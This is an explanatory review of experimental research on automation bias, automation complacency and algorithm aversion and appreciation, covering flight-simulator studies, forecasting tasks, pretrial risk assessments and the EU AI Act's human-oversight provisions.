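# Automation Bias and How People Use Algorithmic Advice: The Experimental Evidence

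## Do people catch the mistakes of an automated aid?

In many jobs, people now make decisions with advice from a computer. For example, a cockpit display tells a pilot to shut down an engine, or a program marks a spot on an X-ray that a doctor may have overlooked. The person is there partly to catch the computer's mistakes. Researchers have tested how well people do this since the early 1990s, first in flight simulators and later in hospitals, courts and offices. Their practical aim is to learn whether the person and the system together decide better than either would alone.

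The subject grew out of aviation. Human error had contributed to many accidents, and the industry and its regulators responded by automating more of the cockpit. In *Automation*, a final report to the US space agency NASA, Skitka argued that this might create new kinds of human error rather than eliminate it. The concern has since spread well beyond aircraft. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, overreliance on AI and autonomous systems has already caused harms ranging from false legal accusations to deaths.

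A **decision aid** is a system that alerts a person to something or recommends a decision, but leaves the person to decide. A car's satellite navigation is one example. **Automation bias** means relying on a decision aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself, as when a driver follows the spoken directions and stops reading the road signs.

Automation bias can lead to two kinds of error. An **omission error** is a failure to act on a problem because the aid did not flag it. For example, someone who mistypes "from" as "form" leaves the mistake in a letter because the spell-checker did not underline it. A **commission error** is following an aid's wrong advice although other available information contradicts it. For example, a driver follows a navigation system's directions past a no-entry sign into a one-way street.

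**Automation complacency** means monitoring an automated system so little that one misses its failures or notices them late. For example, a driver using cruise control that keeps a set distance from the car ahead may look down at a phone and see too late that the system has not slowed the car. Complacency overlaps with automation bias, since a person who has stopped watching will also miss whatever the aid misses. In *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017) treat complacency as a flawed way of monitoring and automation bias as a flawed way of deciding.

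### A flight task with and without an aid

People also miss things without an automated aid, so counting the errors they make with one does not show whether the aid contributed to them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, therefore gave the same events to people with an aid and people without one.

Eighty undergraduates, tested one at a time, used a simplified computer flight simulation developed by NASA. The screen had four parts. In the first, the student used a joystick to keep a symbol for the aircraft lined up with a moving circle, which took the most constant attention. The second was a map on which the aircraft moved slowly from left to right, and the student had to press a button each time it passed a marked point. The third showed gauges. When a gauge went into its red zone, the student had to press the matching button, or a reset button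 if three went red together. If the student did nothing, the gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. Each student completed eight flights, which took a little more than an hour in all and included 100 of these map and gauge events.

For half the students, the fourth part of the screen displayed messages from a decision aid, which announced events and recommended what to do. The aid was right on 88 of the 100 events. On six it gave no message, although the map or gauges showed that a response was needed. On another six it gave a directive that was inconsistent with the map or gauges. The experimenters told these students beforehand that the aid could fail in both ways and that the other instruments were always accurate. Afterwards, every student in the group recalled that the instruments were always accurate. They could therefore have caught any of the aid's mistakes by checking the other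 instruments on the screen and trusting them over the aid.

Students with the aid often did not catch its mistakes. They missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to flag, or 41%, compared with 0.18, or 3%, for students without it. (The discussion in Skitka's report gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but a mean of 2.44 misses implies 59%.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives, or 65%. Only one followed none, and nearly half followed five or six.

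The students' own estimates suggest that they did not trust the aid blindly. The aid announced 94% of events, and by Skitka's calculation 94% of its directives were correct. The students put both figures at about 81 or 82%. They underestimated the aid but still followed most of its bad advice. Students who gave higher estimates of how often the aid misdirected them tended to make fewer errors of both kinds, so doubt seems to have offered some protection.

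Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it, with 88.67 correct responses against 83.68. The summary of the 1999 article states that people without the aid out-performed people with it, which is true of the unflagged events but not of the full set. The means in Skitka's report show where the difference arose.

| Events | Number | Correct with aid | Correct without aid | Difference |
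|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid right | 88 | 83.03 | 71.85 | +11.18 |
| Aid silent | 6 | 3.56 | 5.82 | −2.26 |
| Aid gave a wrong directive | 6 | 2.08 | 6.00 | −3.92 |
| All events | 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 | +4.99 |

The aid added about 11.2 correct responses on the 88 events where it was right and removed about 6.2 on the 12 where it was wrong or silent. (The rows differ from the totals by a hundredth or so because of rounding.) That is a gain of about 0.13 of a correct response per event when the aid was right (11.18 ÷ 88) and a loss of about 0.52 per event when it failed (6.19 ÷ 12), so one failure cancelled the gain from roughly four successes.

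This gives a rough idea of how accurate the aid had to be to be worth having. Skitka and colleagues did not publish such a figure; what follows is arithmetic on their means. If *p* is the share of events on which the aid is right, gain and loss cancel when

0.127 × *p* = 0.516 × (1 − *p*),

which gives *p* ≈ 0.80. On this task an aid that was right more than about 80% of the time would have helped, and a less accurate one would have done harm.

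The calculation assumes that people would behave the same way with a better or worse aid, which is doubtful, since the more sceptical students made fewer errors. It also treats all errors as equally serious. If an error on the twelve bad events were twice as serious as an error on the others, the break-even point would rise to 89%, and this aid, at 88%, would have done slightly more harm than good. A count of correct responses is a poor measure of safety when a missed alarm can kill people and a late radio call only annoys a controller.

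Two scoring rules, however, probably favor the unaided students, so the real break-even point may be somewhat below 80%. On the unflagged events, Skitka counted any button press as a detection, even if it was the wrong button, but required the correct response on the 88 ordinary events. The totals also give the unaided students full marks on the six wrong-directive events, because they had no directives to follow.

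The aid would have scored 88 if it had carried out its own directives. The students with the aid scored 88.67, which was better than the students without it but barely better than the aid alone. Skitka remarked on how closely their performance matched the aid's reliability. They responded correctly to between five and six of the twelve events on which the aid failed, but got about five of the other 88 wrong although the aid had them right. If they had kept their score on those 88 events and matched the unaided students on the other twelve, they would have scored about 95.

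The aid also did not free the students to track more accurately with the joystick than the unaided group, and the two groups rated the work as equally difficult.

Later experiments found similar patterns. When Skitka's group ran the task again with 144 students, all with an aid, participants on average missed 1.85 of the six events the aid failed to flag and followed 3.25 of its six wrong directives. *Inhibitory Cognitive Control Allows Automated Advice to Improve Accuracy While Minimizing Misuse* reports an experiment in which 24 people each made 2,400 judgements about whether two aircraft would come too close together, sometimes unassisted and sometimes with an aid that was right 90% of the time. Compared with working unassisted, they were more accurate when the aid was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The same people worked both ways, so the drop cannot come from a difference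 between groups.

### Professional pilots

Simulator studies provide little evidence that airline pilots check an automated aid more carefully than undergraduates earning course credit, even though pilots have far more training and responsibility and the students have nothing to lose.

Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, gave crews a simulated emergency that ended in a decision about shutting down an engine. In the version that Skitka later adapted for students, the automated monitor indicates that one engine is badly damaged, while the traditional instruments point to the other. Shutting down the wrong one could leave the aircraft without enough power to reach an airport. Some crews used a paper checklist and others used electronic ones, including a type that sensed the state of the aircraft's systems. Of the crews with the self-sensing checklist, 75% followed it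 and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those with paper, according to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000).

A quarter of the crews using a paper checklist made the mistake, so the emergency was hard even without electronic help. The error rate was three times as high with the electronic checklist. Mosier and colleagues concluded that such a checklist leads crews to rely on it for the state of the aircraft instead of checking the aircraft itself. They had the same worry about crews who ran through the steps from memory, which suggests that any procedure that lets people skip gathering information can cause the problem, computerised or not.

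In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots who already flew "glass cockpits", in which computer screens replace most of the dials. The pilots flew simulated trips from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. Some automated functions failed without any alert, and the pilots missed 55% of these failures.

The pilots also received a false alarm. The system that monitors the engines and alerts the crew indicated an engine fire, but no other cockpit instrument did. Every pilot shut down the engine, which was working normally, even though the experimenters had reminded them before the flight of five other signs of an engine fire they could check.

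The pilots had just shut down an engine because of a fire alert alone. Yet in a questionnaire after the flight, Aviation Today reported, they answered that the alert was not enough to diagnose a fire and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. Obeying a fire warning at once may be reasonable, because real fires are dangerous and a pilot may have little time to think, but the pilots did not defend their decision on those grounds.

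The pilots' memories may explain how they could hold both positions. In the 1998 study, 67% of the pilots recalled seeing at least one further sign of fire, although the simulator had shown none. The researchers called this "phantom memory". It makes relying on operators' own accounts of whether they check an aid a problem, because a pilot may sincerely report having confirmed an alarm without having done so. Phantom memories also occurred in a 2001 follow-up, which included two-person crews. Two crews in that study kept the engine running, and both knew and reported that no other sign was present.

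Suggested flight routes can mislead pilots, as alarms can. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Layton, Smith and McCoy of a computer tool for planning routes. When the tool suggested a route early on, pilots tended to favour it, even if it was a poor route because the computer had limited information about the situation. Pilots have more time to choose a route than to respond to a fire warning, so haste cannot explain all of these errors.

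Unlike the student experiment, the pilot studies focused on moments when the automation was wrong, and the 1998 study had no group of pilots flying the same events unaided. The studies show that experienced professionals make both kinds of error, sometimes at very high rates. Because they did not count the problems the automation helped pilots catch, we cannot tell from them whether it made the flights safer or more dangerous overall.

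### Watching a system that usually works

In these experiments, people had to judge a message or notice that one was missing. Research on complacency uses a simpler task, in which a machine manages a system and a person watches for the machine to fail.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. They had 40 people fly a computer simulation for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. They also had to spot any malfunctions the routine missed. The routine's reliability, meaning the share of malfunctions it caught, stayed either low or high for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for the others.

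People caught 33% of the automated routine's failures when its reliability was constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. The gap opened after about 20 minutes, so a short trial of how well people supervise a system could easily miss it. The changing routine was no more reliable on average than the constant ones, since it alternated between the same two levels. People apparently stayed alert because they could not settle into an expectation of how it would perform. This is a problem for designers, who normally try to make a machine behave as consistently as they can.

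When monitoring was the only task, participants caught nearly all the failures, whether or not the routine's reliability varied. So they were able to see the failures, and missed them only when they also had to attend to the steering and the fuel. A real cockpit resembles the busier condition. People usually install an automated monitor to free the operator for other work, and that work makes the monitor's failures hard to catch.

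Trained people also miss problems when they use automated aids. In studies that Mosier, Fischer and colleagues review, pilots were less likely to detect engine malfunctions, and air traffic controllers less likely to detect aircraft on conflicting paths, with automated support than when working by hand.

Some researchers dispute that every failure of this kind should be called complacency. Moray, Inagaki and Itoh argued in 2000 that people should check a system only about as often as its reliability warrants, because attention is limited and someone who constantly inspects a machine that hardly ever fails is neglecting something else. On this view, a missed failure alone is weak evidence of complacency, since one must also know how often a sensible operator would have checked. The argument is persuasive for laboratory studies, where experimenters make failures far more frequent than they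 are in service. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues find the idea reasonable but point out that aircraft automation is now so reliable that pilots who followed the rule would hardly monitor it at all.

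## Why do people miss an automated aid's mistakes, and what helps?

For years, researchers treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems, studying the first in monitoring experiments and the second in decision experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed both sets of studies in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* and argued that the problems overlap, with attention central to both. When a machine seems to be handling one of a person's tasks, the person attends to the others. If the machine then misses a fault, the person may miss it too.

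This explains omission errors fairly easily, but commission errors are harder to explain because the aid's message draws attention to what the person should check.

### Not looking, not taking in, not believing

A person can follow wrong advice without looking at the information that contradicts it. They can also look at the information without taking it in. Or they can understand that it contradicts the aid but discount it, because they think the aid is more likely to be right. The remedy depends on the cause. Moving a gauge next to the aid's message might help someone who never looked at the gauge, but not someone who read it and believed the aid instead.

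Skitka tested for discounting with three written scenarios, in which students imagined being a pilot, a driver or a supervisor at a nuclear plant. In each, a computer and a set of gauges disagreed. For example, the pilot's computer reported a fire in one engine, while the gauges showed that engine running normally and the other one failing. The students repeatedly chose which source to follow as the stated reliability of each changed. In one version, the computer was right 50% of the time and the gauges 80%.

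Each choice counted as +1 for the computer or −1 for the gauges. Since the reliabilities balanced out, someone with no preference would average zero. The averages were 0.01 for the 70 students in the aircraft study, −0.01 for the 69 in the car study and 0.04 for the 61 in the nuclear study. In the aircraft study, most choices went to the more reliable source. Skitka concluded that people in the flight simulation had followed wrong directives because they failed to check the gauges, not because they thought less of the gauges than of the computer.

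The averages hide differences, though. Students in the aircraft study fell into two clusters, one leaning towards the computer and the other towards the gauges. In the other two studies, students tended to favour whichever source called for action. The average in the nuclear study was 0.36 when the computer recommended shutting down the reactor and −0.38 when the gauges indicated a shutdown. Aids usually recommend action, so some commission errors that look like trust in computers may come from a readiness to act.

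A written scenario also removes most of the ways attention can fail. The student does not have to find the gauge, read it while steering or guess how reliable it is. The scenarios therefore show that people on average do not discount gauges when they are given all the facts, but they do not show what a busy operator does with a reading.

Manzey and colleagues had participants diagnose faults in a simulated life-support system with the help of an automated aid. Participants could call up the readings they needed to test the aid's diagnosis, so the experimenters could see what each person had checked. Some of the people who followed a wrong diagnosis had checked too little. Others had called up all the necessary readings but did not notice that these contradicted the aid.

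A person can therefore carry out every step of a check and still miss the contradiction, so a remedy that only makes people look will not always work.

People do discount contrary evidence outside the laboratory. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) describe how US Patriot missile crews in the 2003 Iraq War followed the system's classification of aircraft as threats although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong. The missiles hit a British and an American aircraft and killed three people. Jovchevski and colleagues call automation bias "weak" when people do not consult the contrary evidence, which they regard as closer to negligence, and "strong" when people know of the evidence and follow the system anyway, which they regard as an unwarranted surrender of judgement. People who check all the evidence but still miss the error fit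 neither description well, and it is harder to say what they did wrong.

### How care wears off and returns

Parasuraman and Manzey combined these findings in a model. It begins with complacency potential, a person's inclination to watch a system less closely. This depends on the person, including their attitude to technology, and on the system, including how reliable and consistent it is. Whether the inclination leads to a lapse in attention depends on the situation, such as how much other work there is and whether the person must answer for the result. During a lapse, the person gathers less information or processes it less thoroughly. This leads to an error only if the aid fails at that moment, and the aid is usually right.

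The model also includes two feedback loops. Each time someone skips a check without any bad result, they save effort and learn that skipping seems safe, so they become more likely to skip the next one. When they see the aid fail, they trust it less and start checking again. A very reliable aid rarely fails, so its users can grow careless over long uneventful periods with little to prompt them to resume checking.

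The model fits the 1993 monitoring experiment, in which people caught far more failures when the automated routine's reliability kept changing. But it is so broad that few results could contradict it, and Parasuraman and Manzey offered it mainly as a framework for further research.

Automation bias also occurs in people who have only one task, such as interpreting a heart tracing, according to a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera that Jovchevski and colleagues cite. This qualifies the claim that complacency arises when several tasks compete for attention. Romeo and Conti (2025) reviewed 35 experiments with 19,774 participants in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, published in *AI & Society*, and concluded that the effort of verifying the aid is a large part of the problem. Someone with only one task may therefore still accept advice that is hard to check.

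### When is it reasonable not to check?

In the model, a skipped check counts as a lapse, but Moray and Inagaki argue that skipping it may be sensible when a system is very reliable, and that a missed failure alone does not prove complacency.

Researchers responded by measuring how people checked the aid, rather than inferring complacency from bad outcomes. In the life-support experiments, they could list the readings needed to confirm or rule out a diagnosis and compare that list with the readings each participant had called up. If a diagnosis required four readings and a participant looked at only two, the participant had not verified it, even if the aid turned out to be right.

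This reply answers only part of the objection, because the checks needed for certainty may not be worth making. Suppose a check takes ten seconds and always catches a wrong diagnosis, and a wrong diagnosis wastes an hour. Checking then saves time on average only if the aid is wrong more than once in 360 diagnoses. With a better aid, a sensible person in a hurry would skip the check. If a wrong diagnosis could kill someone, the same person should check even an extremely reliable aid. The reply succeeds where the job requires people to verify every diagnosis or where mistakes are grave. In routine work with small stakes, Moray and Inagaki may well be right.

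This defense is weaker for the students in the flight simulation, who believed that nearly one directive in five was wrong and had the gauges on the same screen. Given their own estimate of the error rate, glancing at the gauges was worthwhile unless it badly disrupted their steering.

### Crews, prompts, training and accountability

Adding a second person did not reduce either kind of error in Skitka's experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the pilot steered and pressed the buttons while the co-pilot helped watch the displays and worked through multiplication problems.

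Two people may each rely on the other to keep watch. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. But the co-pilots in Skitka's experiment also had sums to do, so its result does not show how useful a second person with no other work would be.

Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive from the aid, and this made no difference either. The experiment also compared three kinds of training. One group learned that they could check the aid against the other instruments, and a second group learned that they must. The third group learned that they must check everything, and also learned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on such aids, as well as the omission and commission errors it causes and how to avoid them.

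| Training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| Told they could verify | 3.84 |
| Told they must verify | 3.31 |
| Told they must verify and taught about the bias | 2.59 |

The difference between "could" and "must" was small enough to be chance. Teaching students about the bias had a clearer effect, cutting commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions, but it did not reduce omission errors. This makes sense, because a directive gives a trained person something to check and a moment to check it, while an aid that misses a fault gives no cue. To catch the fault, the person must watch the instruments constantly, and knowing about the bias does not make that easier.

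Training of this kind did not help professional pilots in the 2001 follow-up, and even the students who knew about the bias followed 43% of the wrong directives. Parasuraman and Manzey's statement that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions" is therefore right if "prevented" means eliminated, but too strong if it means that training has no effect.

In the life-support experiments, participants who encountered wrong diagnoses during training later checked the aid more thoroughly than those who had only been told it could fail. The model predicts this, since a failure in training can make people careful again before a failure at work does any damage. But some people checked everything and still missed the contradiction, so more checking is not a complete solution.

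The evidence on accountability is mixed. In an experiment published in 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick held some students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions, and these students made fewer errors. Romeo and Conti, however, write that accountability "lacks empirical support" as a remedy, citing Lyell and Coiera's earlier review and a 2023 experiment by Kupfer and colleagues. In that experiment, 93 people used an AI dashboard to select job candidates. Telling them that the AI could make errors made them check the dashboard more thoroughly, but emphasising their responsibility did not.

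Romeo and Conti searched only for studies published since 2015, so their review did not include the experiment from 2000. The results may also be compatible, because reminding people that they are responsible is a weaker measure than making them answer for their accuracy. "Lacks empirical support" overstates the case against accountability, but stating in a job description that someone is responsible may do little.

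### Explanations, confidence and deciding first

The explanations that newer systems give for their advice have mostly been less help in spotting mistakes than many designers hoped. Romeo and Conti found that explanations often fail to improve decisions and can increase trust in wrong advice. People may treat an explanation as a sign that the system is competent, without examining its content.

*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people made a choice and then saw an AI suggestion with an explanation. When the suggestion was wrong, text explanations misled people without AI experience 73.3% of the time and people with experience 36.9% of the time. Bar charts misled experienced people most, at 59.0%. These figures come from small subgroups, so the exact ranking of formats may not hold up, but they give little reason to expect one style of explanation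 to suit everyone.

Explanations are more useful when they make the advice easier to check. Romeo and Conti describe a maze-solving experiment by Vasconcelos and colleagues, with 731 people, in which explanations that did this reduced overreliance. A route drawn through a difficult maze is much quicker to check than to find. The effort of correcting a mistake also matters. In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels suggested by an AI system and were less likely to correct wrong ones when a correction took extra work.

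A system can also state how certain it is. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with about 200 people, who each saw an explanation of the AI's answer, an explanation of its uncertainty, or no explanation. The groups did not differ in how confident they were or in how much they said they relied on the AI. Participants were more confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale. What people say about their reliance may also differ from what they do, as with the pilots who remembered nonexistent signs of fire.

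A remedy can also reduce overreliance by making people reject good advice. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises a randomised experiment in which 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities in pictures with advice from a language model. The experimenters tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task, but they generally didn't make people better at telling good advice from bad. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of measures of reliance, also found that several remedies had no effect on appropriate reliance or made it worse.

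Asking people to decide before they see the advice has shown more promise. In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues tested this and two other ways to make people think harder before accepting AI advice: making them wait for it and showing it only on request. The 199 participants chose substitutes for ingredients. According to Romeo and Conti, the three methods as a group reduced overreliance compared with simple explanations, without worse results when the AI was right. Participants liked the methods less because they took more mental effort. In a 2024 experiment by Agudo and colleagues on judging a defendant's guilt, people who saw the AI's assessment before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

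Deciding before seeing advice may make people cling to their first answer. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports an experiment in which cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the public made an identification before seeing advice. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. Because everyone decided first, the experiment cannot show that this order caused the underreliance, but it does show that deciding first does not eliminate it.

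People are more likely to keep their first answer when they are confident in it. In a study of visual puzzles in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people who were least confident in their first answer adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time, compared with 35.9% for the most confident. This is sensible if confident people are usually right. If they aren't, deciding before seeing the AI's answer will make them keep their own mistakes as well as helping them avoid the AI's.

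### What the EU AI Act asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or law enforcement. The company that provides such a system must enable the people overseeing it to "remain aware" of the tendency to over-rely on its output (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025, *Automation Bias in the AI Act*). Automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names.

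This duty does not apply yet, because an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed it from its original start date of 2 August 2026. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, according to the National Law Review, and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into products, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association.

The closest experimental test of the Act's requirement is Skitka's study, in which training made students aware of the bias. The training reduced commission errors but not omission errors. Overseers who know about the bias might therefore question more of a system's wrong recommendations but still overlook the cases it fails to flag.

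Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act places the awareness duty on the provider, although the bias occurs in the organisation that uses the system. The provider can write a warning or design a better screen, but it usually cannot decide how many cases an overseer must handle in an hour or whether anyone reviews the overseer's accuracy. The organisation using the system must choose overseers with the necessary skills and competence, but the Act does not make it responsible for keeping them aware of the bias. Laux and Ruschemeier propose holding both the provider and the organisation accountable, through technical standards that refer to current research on how people use AI. Enforcement would remain difficult, because proving that an overseer relied too much on a system often requires knowing what the right decision would have been.

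## Do people give an algorithm's forecast the right weight?

In the flight simulator, people relied on a computer's advice more than they should have. Researchers who study forecasting have long worried that people rely on algorithms too little. Statistical formulas usually predict outcomes such as students' success more accurately than people do, yet people often follow a person's forecast instead.

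**Algorithm aversion** is the tendency to choose a human forecast over a more accurate algorithmic one, especially after seeing the algorithm err. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) named this tendency in *Algorithm Aversion* and ran five studies to test whether seeing an algorithm err causes it.

### Losing faith in a model that makes mistakes

In Study 1, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. For each of a series of real past applicants, they read eight facts, such as test scores and work experience, and forecast the applicant's percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made forecasts from the same facts.

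The study had a practice round of 15 applicants. One group saw the model's forecasts and the true results, a second group made their own forecasts and saw the results, and a third group saw both sets of forecasts. A control group skipped the practice. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine their bonus for ten more applicants. The bonus was a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the true result.

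People who had seen the model perform were much less likely to bet on it. The published test statistic implies a gap of roughly 40 percentage points between those who saw both sets of forecasts and those who never saw the model's, assuming that choices overall were fairly evenly split. Avoiding the model cost participants money, since its forecasts would have earned them $1.78 on average and their own only $1.38.

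Participants also rated their confidence from 1 (none) to 5 (a lot).

| Forecasts seen in practice | Confidence in the model | Confidence in own forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Own only | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| Model's only | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Seeing the model's errors lowered people's confidence in it by about half a point, but seeing their own errors, which were larger on average, did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. People who had watched the model therefore ended up about as confident in it as in themselves, and across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

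Across the five studies, 83% of the participants who saw both the model's and the human forecasts saw the model do better. They were still less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it forecast, although in one of the four studies that allowed this comparison, the difference could have been due to chance.

Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because people's initial expectations were far too high. In another of the studies, participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Those with no practice expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got 6 right, and participants got about 2. People's mistake was to lose confidence in the model for falling short but not in themselves.

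Seeing the model err put people off using it even in the airline task, where they made nearly twice as much error as the model. In the admissions task, participants may have missed the model's advantage, because it was off by 23 percentiles on average during practice and they were off by 27, a difference that is hard to notice over 15 forecasts. Pride in their own forecasts was not the only reason people avoided the model, since the effect also appeared when they chose between the model and a stranger.

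Later research by Dietvorst and Bharti, described in Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, suggests that people accept the risk of a very bad human forecast for a better chance of a very good one. That may be true in some settings, but it does not explain the airline results well, because participants there thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction.

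In a follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey looked for a way to get people to use an imperfect model. They told 288 people that a model forecasting students' percentiles on a mathematics test was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When participants had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose to use them. When they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, 76% did, and when they could overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts, 73% did.

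People who could adjust the model's forecasts also made more accurate forecasts. The benefit probably came from getting people to use the model, since adjustments often make a model's forecasts worse. Those allowed to move each forecast by up to 10 percentiles moved it by fewer than five on average. In a later study in the same paper, the size of the permitted adjustment did not affect how many people used the model, which suggests that they cared more about having some say in the result than about how much say they had.

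### Measuring how far people move

A choice between two forecasters cannot show that someone took advice partly into account. For that, researchers use the **weight of advice**, the share of the distance from a person's first estimate to the advice that the person moves after seeing it:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose someone guesses that a jar holds 200 sweets, hears an estimate of 300 and changes the guess to 230. The weight of advice is 30 ÷ 100, or 0.3. Ignoring the advice would give 0, and adopting it completely would give 1.

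Giving advice more weight is better only if the advice is good enough to justify it. When the advice comes from one other person who knows about as much as you do, it is generally best to average the two estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. People typically give it only 0.30 to 0.35, so they underuse advice from other people too.

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) used this measure in *Algorithm appreciation* to compare reactions to the same advice under different labels. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph and then received an estimate of 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Some read that it was the average guess of earlier participants, and others read that an algorithm had calculated it from those guesses. Both descriptions were true, because the algorithm took the average.

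| Task | Weight of advice, "people" | Weight of advice, "algorithm" |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing a person's weight | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Predicting songs' chart positions | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Predicting romantic attraction | 0.26 | 0.38 |

Logg and her co-authors call this **algorithm appreciation**, meaning that people give the same advice more weight when they are told it comes from an algorithm rather than a person. When 119 researchers, recruited mainly through a mailing list on judgement and decision making, predicted the outcome of the attraction experiment, on average they wrongly expected people to prefer the human advice.

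People favoured the algorithm less when the alternative was their own judgement. In a version of the airline task without practice, 88% of participants preferred to stake their bonus on the algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% preferred it to their own.

The preference for algorithmic advice also disappeared among experienced forecasters. Logg and colleagues gave the same advice to 301 members of the public and 70 US national security professionals. The professionals gave the advice little weight, whether or not it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. When it was, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. This comparison rests on only three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance to an event that happened. The two groups also differed in many ways besides expertise.

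People can give an algorithm more weight than a person and still give it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, some received the guess of one randomly chosen person and others received an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. Participants should have given the single guess a weight of about 0.5 but gave it 0.24. They should have given the algorithm's estimate a weight close to 1 but gave it 0.34, which was a larger shortfall.

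### Why the two findings are compatible

Dietvorst's main result comes from people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes and had to choose either its forecasts or a human's, whereas Logg's participants had seen no track record and could adjust their own estimates partway toward the advice. Logg also compared advice from an algorithm with advice from other people, but most of Dietvorst's studies compared the algorithm with the participant's own forecasts.

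The same person could easily show both algorithm appreciation and algorithm aversion. Someone might move 40% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate and 25% of the way towards a stranger's, and still trust their own judgement most. After watching the algorithm miss a few times, that person might refuse to bet on it. Dietvorst's data also contain some evidence of appreciation, since participants who had not seen the model make forecasts were more confident in it than in themselves.

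Larger reviews also suggest that people have no fixed attitude to algorithms. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis, pools the results of more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. According to MIT's *How we really judge AI*, it concludes that people favour AI only when they think it is more capable than humans and see no need for personal treatment. For example, MIT Sloan says people prefer AI for predicting a product's sales. Logg's attraction experiment fits this theory poorly, because romantic taste seems very personal.

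Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of consumer research, covering 76,142 people, and found a slight average aversion to AI. Responses to AI and to the alternative differed by 0.21 standard deviations, so they overlapped heavily. The aversion varied with the kind of AI and its use, and Zehnle and colleagues argue that it often results from how researchers run their studies.

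These reviews measure what people prefer, which may have little to do with whether they use advice well. An experiment can test how well people use advice only if it scores their predictions against actual outcomes.

### Predicting what defendants will do

US courts often give judges a **risk assessment**, a statistical score that predicts, for example, whether a defendant released before trial will be rearrested or miss court. The judge still makes the decision. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested how 554 members of the public, recruited online, used such a score.

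Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants, drawn from a pool of 500, and estimated the chance that each would be rearrested or miss court if released. All the defendants had been released, so Green and Chen knew what happened. The control group saw only the profiles, while the other group also saw the algorithm's score. The profiles included race and gender, which the score did not use.

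Participants earned money according to the Brier reward:

reward = 1 − (prediction − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the defendant was rearrested or missed court and 0 otherwise. A prediction of 30% earns 0.91 (1 − 0.3²) if the defendant did neither and 0.51 (1 − 0.7²) if the defendant did either. Someone who believes the chance is 30% earns most on average by answering 30%, so the rule gives people a reason to report what they believe.

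| Who predicted | Average reward | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| People without the score | 0.756 | 17.7% |
| People with the score | 0.786 | 14.8% |
| Risk assessment alone | 0.807 | 10.1% |

A false positive here is a prediction above the 50% threshold for a defendant who caused no trouble. People did better with the score on both measures, but they would have done better still by copying it. They gained 0.030 out of a possible 0.051, or 59%. Only 24% of the people given the score outperformed it on the 25 cases they each judged.

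The rewards look high because even uninformative forecasts earn a lot on this scale. Answering 50% every time earns 0.75, only slightly less than people earned without the score. In the larger set of released defendants from which the cases came, 29.8% were rearrested or missed court. If the rate was similar in the 500 cases, answering 30% for everyone would have earned about 0.79, slightly more than people earned with the score.

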